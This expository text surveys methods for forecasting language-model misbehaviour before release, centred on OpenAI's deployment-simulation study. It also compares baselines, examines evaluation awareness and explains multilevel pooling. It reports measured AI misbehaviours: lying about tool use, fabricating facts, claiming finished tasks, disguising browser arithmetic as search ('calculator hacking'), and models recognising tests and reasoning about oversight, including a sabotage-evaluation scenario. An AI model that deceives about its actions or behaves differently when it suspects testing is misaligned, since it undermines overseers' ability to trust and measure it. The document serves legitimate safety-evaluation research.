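A developer that keeps its users' conversations can draw test contexts from them instead of inventing new ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts after release. The researchers work at OpenAI, which built the models and holds the conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the check.

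### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers start with a random sample of conversations with a model already in use, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the candidate, the model awaiting release, write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or sexual material, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the candidate's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

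In personnel terms, this is a work sample. Each conversation is a context in which the candidate model is run once, and the average over contexts estimates the model's general level of misbehaviour. The forecast doesn't require comparing the model with others.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

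The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, and only those for GPT-5.4 were blinded to the outcome. The team registered a first set in March 2026, before the release, then improved its software and registered a second set in April, a day before anyone looked at the live results. It later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting each one made the simulation look worse by comparison.

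Because the same grader produces both the predictor and the criterion, its mistakes can make a forecast look accurate. If it flags a certain kind of harmless reply, it will do so before and after the release, and the two rates will agree although both are too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes a mistake of this kind, in which a low score on hateful content came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

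### A rival forecast fitted to three models

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Models fail these far more often than they misbehave in ordinary use, so a failure rate has to be converted before it can serve as a forecast. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

$$\ln q_m=\alpha\,\ln x_m+\beta$$

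where $x_m$ is the share of difficult prompts that model $m$ failed and $q_m$ is its rate of misbehaviour in live use. They fitted it to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test result to get a forecast. This is a prediction across versions, with one data point per model. Three points and two parameters leave a single degree of freedom.

The results for sexual content show how badly such a line can go wrong.

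| Model | Difficult prompts failed | Live rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 (line: 53.9; simulation: 92.1) |

Among the three earlier models, those that failed more prompts misbehaved less in live use, with a correlation of −.99 between the logarithms of the two rates. The fitted line therefore slopes downwards, and GPT-5.4's high failure rate produced a low forecast. Its actual live rate was the highest of the four. Fisher's standard error, $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, is infinite for three models, so even a correlation this close to −1 can't reliably predict the result for a fourth.

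The simulation gave the better estimate for GPT-5.4 in 6 of the 9 categories that have difficult prompts. To test the overall difference, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of flagged replies, then compared the average scores. If neither method were better, each of the nine differences in score could as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs, 24 favour the simulation at least as much as the observed one does, which gives $p = .047$. The researchers do not call this result confirmatory, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

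Nearly all of the simulation's advantage comes from three categories where the line predicted poorly: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed no difficult prompts, and the line predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. In extremism, none of the earlier models had failed a difficult prompt either, so there was almost nothing to fit. A line through three models is a weak baseline, and difficult prompts might predict better with more releases to fit.

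The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the difficult prompts did. In 13 cases, the frequency of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where both models passed every prompt and the researchers counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the prompts got 7. Across all nine categories for GPT-5.4, including those with small changes, each method got seven right.

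### Assuming that nothing will change

A developer can also forecast without testing the candidate, by assuming each behaviour will stay as common as in the last release. For GPT-5.4, this method did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = .66$). Both methods had a median error of about 1.5-fold.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Simulation beats last release's rates | Simulation beats difficult prompts |
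|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 ($p = .64$) | 7 of 9 ($p = .13$) |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 ($p = .20$) | 8 of 9 ($p = .006$) |
| With corrected rival figures, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 ($p = .66$) | 6 of 9 ($p = .047$) |

The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat either rival. Individual categories varied a great deal, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

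| Behaviour | Last release | Simulation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Voicing a suspicion of being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The top three rows dominate the overall comparison because the scoring rule gives most weight to large errors in common behaviours. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. No forecast based on the old model alone could have predicted that increase. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, but they became more common.

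Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate in only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at the categories with large changes favours the simulation, because these are by definition the ones where assuming no change was wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows before a release which categories they will be.

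A developer needs to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a change. For the nine categories with difficult prompts, the paper lists simulated and real changes across three releases, 27 cases in all. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases. It got the direction right in 10 of those 12, and the real change was also at least 1.5-fold in 7 of them.

### A correlation of .91 between forecasts and outcomes

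Across the three releases, forecast and actual rates correlate at .91 on a logarithmic scale. That would be an extraordinary validity coefficient in personnel research, but here each of the 60 data points is one behaviour in one release, and some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 2. Any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will therefore produce a high correlation. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates correlate with the actual rates at .88, while the previous release's rates do so at .87.

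The formula for splitting a pooled correlation applies here too, with types of behaviour in place of models. For the 27 cases, it gives the following.

| Forecast and actual rates, logarithmic scale | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 27 cases pooled | .89 |
| Averages of the nine behaviours | .98 |
| Differences among releases, within each behaviour | −.05 |

More than 90 per cent of the variance in both the forecasts and the actual rates is between behaviours, so the pooled figure hardly depends on whether the simulation predicts differences between releases. For self-harm, the forecasts for the three releases were 6.2, 1.3 and 5.5 per 100,000, while the actual rates were 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. The −.05 figure is imprecise because it is based on only three releases per behaviour, and it excludes all kinds of deception.

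The predictions are better when the researchers compare a simulation of the candidate with one of its predecessor, probably because errors that affect both simulations cancel. In the same 27 cases, the simulated change from one model to the next correlates with the real change at .60. But the simulated changes tend to be too small. Extremist content became about 18 times more common with GPT-5.1, from a tiny base, and the simulation predicted less than a doubling. The .60 correlation also comes from only three changes of model, and the behaviours are not independent, since a more permissive model may get worse in several categories at once.

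### A 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous release's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations. Let $q$ be the live rate, $s_{old}$ the simulated rate on the previous model's conversations and $s_{new}$ the simulated rate on the new ones. The forecast error is then a product:

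$$\frac{q}{s_{old}}=\frac{q}{s_{new}}\times\frac{s_{new}}{s_{old}}$$

The ratio $q/s_{new}$ compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, live and simulated, so it reflects faults in the simulated environment. The ratio $s_{new}/s_{old}$ reflects the change in what users ask. This second ratio never differed from 1 by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking.

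Williams and colleagues think the main cause was test software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed it, so the largest errors seem repairable. But before a release, a developer can measure the environment error only for the old model, and a candidate model that uses its tools differently may expose faults that the old one did not.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a measurement. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold. This figure is not comparable with the 1.5-fold median that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives for earlier releases, because it leaves out any change in what users ask. OpenAI now forecasts by comparing one simulation with another. On that basis, it expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce 40 per cent more forbidden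 sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about as much forbidden content overall.

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 at that model's launch in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation too much to check them fairly. In April, it put harassment at about 56 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. In July, it put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 and found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the gap must come from a change in how it measured harassment. A forecast can be tested only if the developer keeps the same measuring procedure until it has the results.

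OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers report that an automated search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but this is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

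### Drift in live traffic

Live use changes over time, so a model has no single rate of misbehaviour to forecast. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the three older models and found that the rate for a typical category varied more within one deployment than from one release to the next. Only the largest changes between releases exceeded the largest changes within a deployment. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these deployments, so the drift combines the effects of new instructions and changes in user behaviour.

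The researchers scored the GPT-5.4 forecasts on a window from 7 to 21 days after release. A forecast that was right for those two weeks could be wrong two months later, even though the model had not changed. They had sampled old conversations from a long period, and now suspect that sampling from the most recent weeks would have worked better.

Drift also complicates the comparison with the last release's rates, because a change in what users ask can look like a change in the model. Running both models on the same conversations separates these two changes, which is another reason to compare simulations with each other.

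### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some evaluations. Williams and colleagues therefore collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real use, simulated deployment and a range of conventional tests, and asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and thoughts about oversight.

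| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 0% | 0.33% |
| Chance to sabotage a safety evaluation | 100% | 43.68% | 96.47% |

Simulated conversations look almost exactly like real ones by these measures, though remarks about being tested are even rarer in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors often prompt such remarks.

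When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised all 299 prisoner's dilemma transcripts as tests, but while playing it hardly ever reasoned about oversight and never mentioned being tested. As a test of cooperation, the game may therefore be less distorted than one would expect from the 100 per cent recognition rate. However, the model may play more generously in anything that looks like a textbook game, without writing down why. To find out, a laboratory would have to compare its moves in an obvious game with its moves in the same game disguised as ordinary work.

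### Simulation with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's logs, but they can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, about what a correlation of .42 would produce if the rates were normally distributed.

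Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Pooled over behaviours and models, simulated and live rates correlated at .65. For each of 18 behaviours, they also ranked the five models by simulated rate and by live rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of .57. Because each ranking compares models on a single behaviour, this result shows that the simulation captured more than which behaviours are common. But the same five models, all from one developer, appear in every ranking, so the 18 behaviours provide much less evidence than 18 separate groups of models would.

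The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat is mostly short chats and contains little tool use.

### From chat replies to shared budgets

A single reply to a ChatGPT user involves no partner and no shared budget, so even perfect forecasts of harassment or invented facts would not be evidence about cooperation among agents. But a firm could adapt the method by truncating each record of a past job just before the agent decides how much to spend, then having the candidate model make that decision.

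Tools are the main practical obstacle. If the candidate buys computing time during the simulation, either it spends real money or the purchase is fake and the simulation has to make up the consequences. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, replaces every tool that could change anything with one that returns made-up responses, which leaves lasting effects untested. These effects matter when agents share a budget, because one agent's spending leaves less for the others.

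Williams and colleagues simulated coding work by agents inside OpenAI, using about 120,000 records of real work. A second language model simulated the tools' responses, and a judge model compared real and simulated records side by side. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated record as the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the level of guessing. This shows that simulated work can look real to one judge. The researchers used the simulation to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, but they do not report whether the forecasts were accurate.

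When the laboratory replays one decision at a time, the history of the job also comes from the old model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns of a chat, but in shared-budget work an agent's earlier spending determines the situations it later faces. Suppose the candidate spends fairly 90 per cent of the time when the budget is ample and 50 per cent when it is nearly empty. If the old model's spending left the budget nearly empty in 30 per cent of the recorded decisions, the forecast is $.70\times.90+.30\times.50=.78$. If the candidate spends less, so that the budget is nearly empty in only 10 per cent of its decisions, it will spend fairly 86 per cent of the time. The laboratory would have to let the candidate and its partners work through whole jobs to capture this difference.

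## Combining other models' data with data on the model at hand

For GPT-5.4, predictions that assumed no change since the last release were about as accurate as those made by simulating the new model. A developer can also combine data from earlier models, which show what is typical, with a test of the new one. A well-weighted average of the two usually has a smaller error than either alone. Statisticians find the weights with a multilevel model, an equation that describes many individuals at once and lets each differ from the rest.

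### The terms of the equation

Let $y_{mc}$ be how often AI model $m$ spends fairly in context $c$, and let $x_{mc}$ be a feature of that context, such as the model's score in the matching version of the public goods game. The equation is

$$y_{mc}=\mu+u_m+(\beta+b_m)\,x_{mc}+\varepsilon_{mc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average level across models, and $u_m$ is how far this model's level lies above or below it. The average slope $\beta$ is how much behaviour changes in a typical model when the feature rises by one unit, and $b_m$ is the difference between this model's slope and that average. The noise $\varepsilon_{mc}$ covers everything else, including context effects that the feature does not capture and chance differences between runs.

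The equation treats $u_m$ and $b_m$ as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, with widths estimated from the data. This assumption lets an analyst use data on some models to learn about others, including new ones. Without it, each model would need a separate analysis.

As written, the equation uses one average slope both for differences between models and for changes within them. Centring separates the two. The analyst subtracts each model's average game score $\bar{x}_m$ from its scores and adds that average as a second predictor:

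$$y_{mc}=\mu+u_m+\beta_B\,\bar{x}_m+(\beta_W+b_m)(x_{mc}-\bar{x}_m)+\varepsilon_{mc}$$

The coefficient $\beta_B$ compares models with different average game scores, and $\beta_W$ compares contexts within a model. In the invented data on three models in three contexts, a single line fitted to all nine points has a slope of +.80. Centring gives the correct slopes, +1 between models and −1 within them.

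Centring a feature such as a deadline matters when models do different work. If firms give urgent jobs mainly to their most reliable models, the models with the most deadlines will look the best behaved, even if a deadline makes each of them behave worse. If every model faces the same contexts, centring changes nothing important, because the feature has the same average for all of them.

### Partial pooling

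The simplest case has no context feature. Suppose earlier models cooperate 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models and 30 points between contexts. A new model averages 40 per cent over 9 contexts. The best estimate of its general level lies between 40 and 60, and the weight on its own data is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}=\frac{100}{100+900/9}=.5$$

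where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between models, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between contexts and $n$ the number of contexts. The new model's average has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{9}=10$ points. A guess based only on earlier models is also typically wrong by 10 points, so the two get equal weight and the estimate is 50 per cent. With 36 contexts, the standard error falls to 5 points, the weight rises to .8 and the estimate is $.8\times40+.2\times60=44$ per cent.

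| Contexts observed | Weight on the model's own data | Estimate | Standard error, own data only | Standard error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | 58% | 30 points | 9.5 points |
| 9 | .50 | 50% | 10 points | 7.1 points |
| 36 | .80 | 44% | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| 144 | .94 | 41% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the pull towards the group average shrinkage. In this example, the earlier models count for as much as nine contexts of direct observation. If they had differed by 5 points instead of 10, they would count for as much as 36, because a new model would then probably be close to their average. The calculation assumes that the laboratory knows the 60 per cent and the two standard deviations exactly, so the pooled standard errors are slightly too small.

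A laboratory can learn more from the earlier models if it ran them in the same nine contexts. Suppose they averaged only 50 per cent there, so these contexts are harder than usual. The new model is then 10 points below the others, not 20. A crossed statistical model accounts for this by adding a term for each context, shared by all the AI models. If such shared differences make up 500 of the 900 units of variance between contexts, only 400 remain as noise. The weight rises to .69, and the estimate is $60-.69\times10=53$ per cent.

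Pooling makes little difference when the measurements are already precise. Kumar and colleagues apply it to their game scores, whose standard errors are at most .253, compared with a standard deviation between models of about 1. By the formula above, even the noisiest score would move only about 6 per cent of the way towards the average.

### Slopes of the opposite sign

Suppose the average slope between game and work within models is .3, and the slopes of individual models have a standard deviation of .3. Zero is then one standard deviation below the average, so about 16 per cent of models have a negative slope. For these models, a context that makes play in the game more generous also makes spending at work less fair.

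A large study of other models does not remove this risk. With 25 models, the average slope could have a standard error as small as .06 and a 95 per cent interval of .18 to .42, clearly above zero. But the next model's slope could easily lie between −.3 and .9. If we estimate that model's slope from nine contexts as −.1, with a standard error of .3, pooling moves the estimate to +.1, but the probability that the true slope is negative is still about 32 per cent.

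The 16 per cent depends on the standard deviation of the slopes, which is hard to estimate from few models. Each model has only one slope, so eight models provide only eight numbers for estimating the standard deviation, however many contexts the laboratory runs. The table shows the uncertainty when the observed standard deviation and the average slope are both .3 and the laboratory has measured each slope without error.

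| Number of models | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Models with a slope of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .18 to .86 | 5% to 36% |
| 8 | .20 to .61 | 7% to 31% |
| 41 | .25 to .38 | 11% to 22% |

Real slopes contain error, and related models reduce the effective number of models, so actual intervals would be wider.

### Estimates from language models

Slopes differ among language models. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted a crossed multilevel model to scores from seven open-weight language models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. One predictor was how many fragments a model's software splits each word into. On reasoning tests, its average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the models' slopes had a standard deviation of 5.8 accuracy points, and these differences accounted for 12.1 per cent of the variance. An analysis with one slope for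 all seven models would have missed these differences.

The 5.8-point figure is very uncertain. With seven models, the interval would run from about 4 to 13 points even if each slope were exact, and six of the seven form three pairs, each from a single developer. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few models, their prior (the assumption they made before seeing the data) strongly shrinks the slopes.

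In the same study, the usefulness of a model's general level depended on the task. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models' general levels accounted for 66.7 per cent of the variance, so a model that did well on one such test tended to do well on others. On reasoning tests they accounted for only 12.7 per cent, while differences specific to a model on a particular benchmark accounted for 46.3 per cent. An agent's general level of cooperation might likewise carry over between some kinds of work and not others.

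A much larger study found slopes almost as variable, relative to their average, as those in the worked example. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimated how scores change with model size across more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The squared average slope was 1.12 times the variance of the slopes, compared with 1 in the example. If the slopes are normally distributed, about 15 per cent would be negative, meaning that larger models score lower. However, each slope describes a combination of benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of tuning, not a single model.

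When Hardy and colleagues instead estimated the general ability behind all six benchmarks, the slope relating it to model size was far more stable than the slope for the benchmark scores. On an index where 1 means that the slope is the same everywhere, general ability scored .97 and the benchmark scores .53, though they caution that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. Size is therefore a better guide to a model's overall ability than to its result on one test.

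Multilevel models can also show which tasks produce steady behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied them to 22 AI models and three benchmarks. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary published in February 2026, reasoning questions about data tables and those about logical fallacies have the same average score, about 83 per cent. Compared with the fallacy questions, models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their results varied more between questions. Knowing which question is asked therefore helps more in forecasting a model's answers about tables than about fallacies.

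NIST's analysis also separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set of all similar questions. Some pairs of AI models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. For accuracy on the wider set, the multilevel model gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

### How prior assumptions set the weights

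When data are scarce, those assumptions can decide the result. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents multilevel analysis software from the UK AI Security Institute and recommends it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In this kind of Bayesian analysis, the analyst states in advance how much models are likely to differ. In one example comparing two models, the prior puts the standard deviation between models at around .1 or less on a log-odds scale. Near a rate of 50 per cent, .1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

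That example has thousands of answers, so the prior hardly affects the estimates. With nine yes-or-no results from a new model and a standard deviation of exactly .1, the model's own data would get only 2 per cent of the weight. With a standard deviation of .5, they would get 36 per cent. Luettgau and colleagues use the wider prior, with a scale of .5, in their example with only ten attempts per task. They argue that a prior at least makes the analyst's assumptions explicit, and they recommend checking what it implies before looking at the data. With few models, a laboratory should also repeat the analysis with several priors and report how much the forecast changes.

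The analysis also has to account for how results vary between tasks. In the same low-data example, which tested agents on 165 tasks, models passed most tasks either every time or never. An equation that assumes a similar chance of success on every task fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues let each task have its own success rate.

### When earlier models are a bad guide

Partial pooling assumes that the new model is drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. A new training method can make this assumption false. For instance, averaging the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and its successor GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games would give a forecast of 26 per cent, which is about 24 points from each model's rate.

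A laboratory can check whether a new model fits the pattern of the others. In the worked example, the variation between models and the error in a nine-context average together have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100+100}=14$ points, so the average for a typical new model should fall within about 28 points of 60 per cent. An average of 20 per cent would be a clear warning against pooling, but 40 per cent would not. The check is weak with so little data. If a new training method had lowered the model's true level to 40 per cent, a check on nine contexts would detect the change only about 22 per cent of the time.

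The laboratory could limit pooling to models that resemble the new one. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied, a model's contributor accounted for 8.6 per cent of the variance in scores and its architecture for 4.2 per cent, which suggests grouping models by source first. But a smaller group gives a worse estimate of how much its members differ. The laboratory could also add a term for the new training method, but at first it has no other models trained that way from which to estimate the term.

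### Pooling or the individual alone?

The main argument for pooling is that it reduces error for most models. In the worked example, with nine contexts, the pooled estimate has a smaller typical error than the model's own average whenever the model's true level is within 17 points of 60 per cent. If levels are normally distributed, about 92 per cent of models fall within that range.

The other 8 per cent include the models that a safety team most wants to find. If an agent's true level is 30 per cent, the pooled estimate will average 45 per cent, so the good record of its predecessors hides half of the shortfall. This error would most benefit a developer whose earlier releases behaved well but whose new release does not.

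Another objection is that there may be no population of models to borrow data from. Messing treats language models as fixed choices in his equations because evaluators usually pick them on purpose and do not want conclusions about models in general. This is reasonable for studying how a few named models behave when each has plenty of data. It does not help a firm that must decide about next month's release before testing it much.

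Data on other individuals also make one individual's results easier to interpret. Wright and Zimmermann (2019), in *Applied Ambulatory Assessment*, describe a psychiatric patient who filled in a diary on 80 of 84 days in hospital. His workload and distress symptoms correlated at .51 across days. Nearly everyone feels worse under stress, so a clinician needs to know how strong this link usually is before treating it as a problem. Wright and Zimmermann therefore want to combine models of single patients with norms from many patients, which requires giving everyone the same standardised assessment. For AI agents, this would mean testing every release in the same set of contexts.

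Norms can serve this purpose without changing the estimate for the individual. When runs are quick, a laboratory should test enough contexts that the estimate depends mostly on the model's own data, as it does at 144 contexts in the example. Pooling is more useful when each context is a whole job that takes hours, or when the laboratory needs to estimate a slope, which usually takes more data than estimating an average. In those cases it should publish the estimate from the model's own data beside the pooled one, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from other models.

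### What a validity report should state

*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that validity cannot be reduced to a single statistic, because the evidence has to support a particular interpretation of the scores. A report should therefore name the decision its evidence is meant to inform. An invented report on an agent that shares a computing budget might contain the following.

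| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether this agent may work alone on jobs near a deadline |
| Unit of analysis | One context, averaged over 20 runs |
| Number of models | The agent itself and 8 earlier models used for pooling |
| Number of contexts | 40 jobs, half of them near a deadline |
| Range | Game contributions of 4 to 17 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3; one to three partners; budgets of $5 to $50 |
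| Relatedness | 5 of the 8 earlier models come from the agent's developer; the 40 jobs come from 10 customers |
| Estimates | The agent's own rate, the pooled rate and the weight on its own data |

The report should give the numbers of models, contexts and runs separately and say which of them its margin of error accounts for. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks models on computer tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

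The range shows where the forecast applies. A firm whose agents work with ten partners, or with budgets of $5,000, would be extrapolating from the example. A buyer choosing among models would need a different report. That report would use the model as the unit of analysis, give the spread of scores among the models on offer, and include a margin of error that reflects how many of those models are independent.
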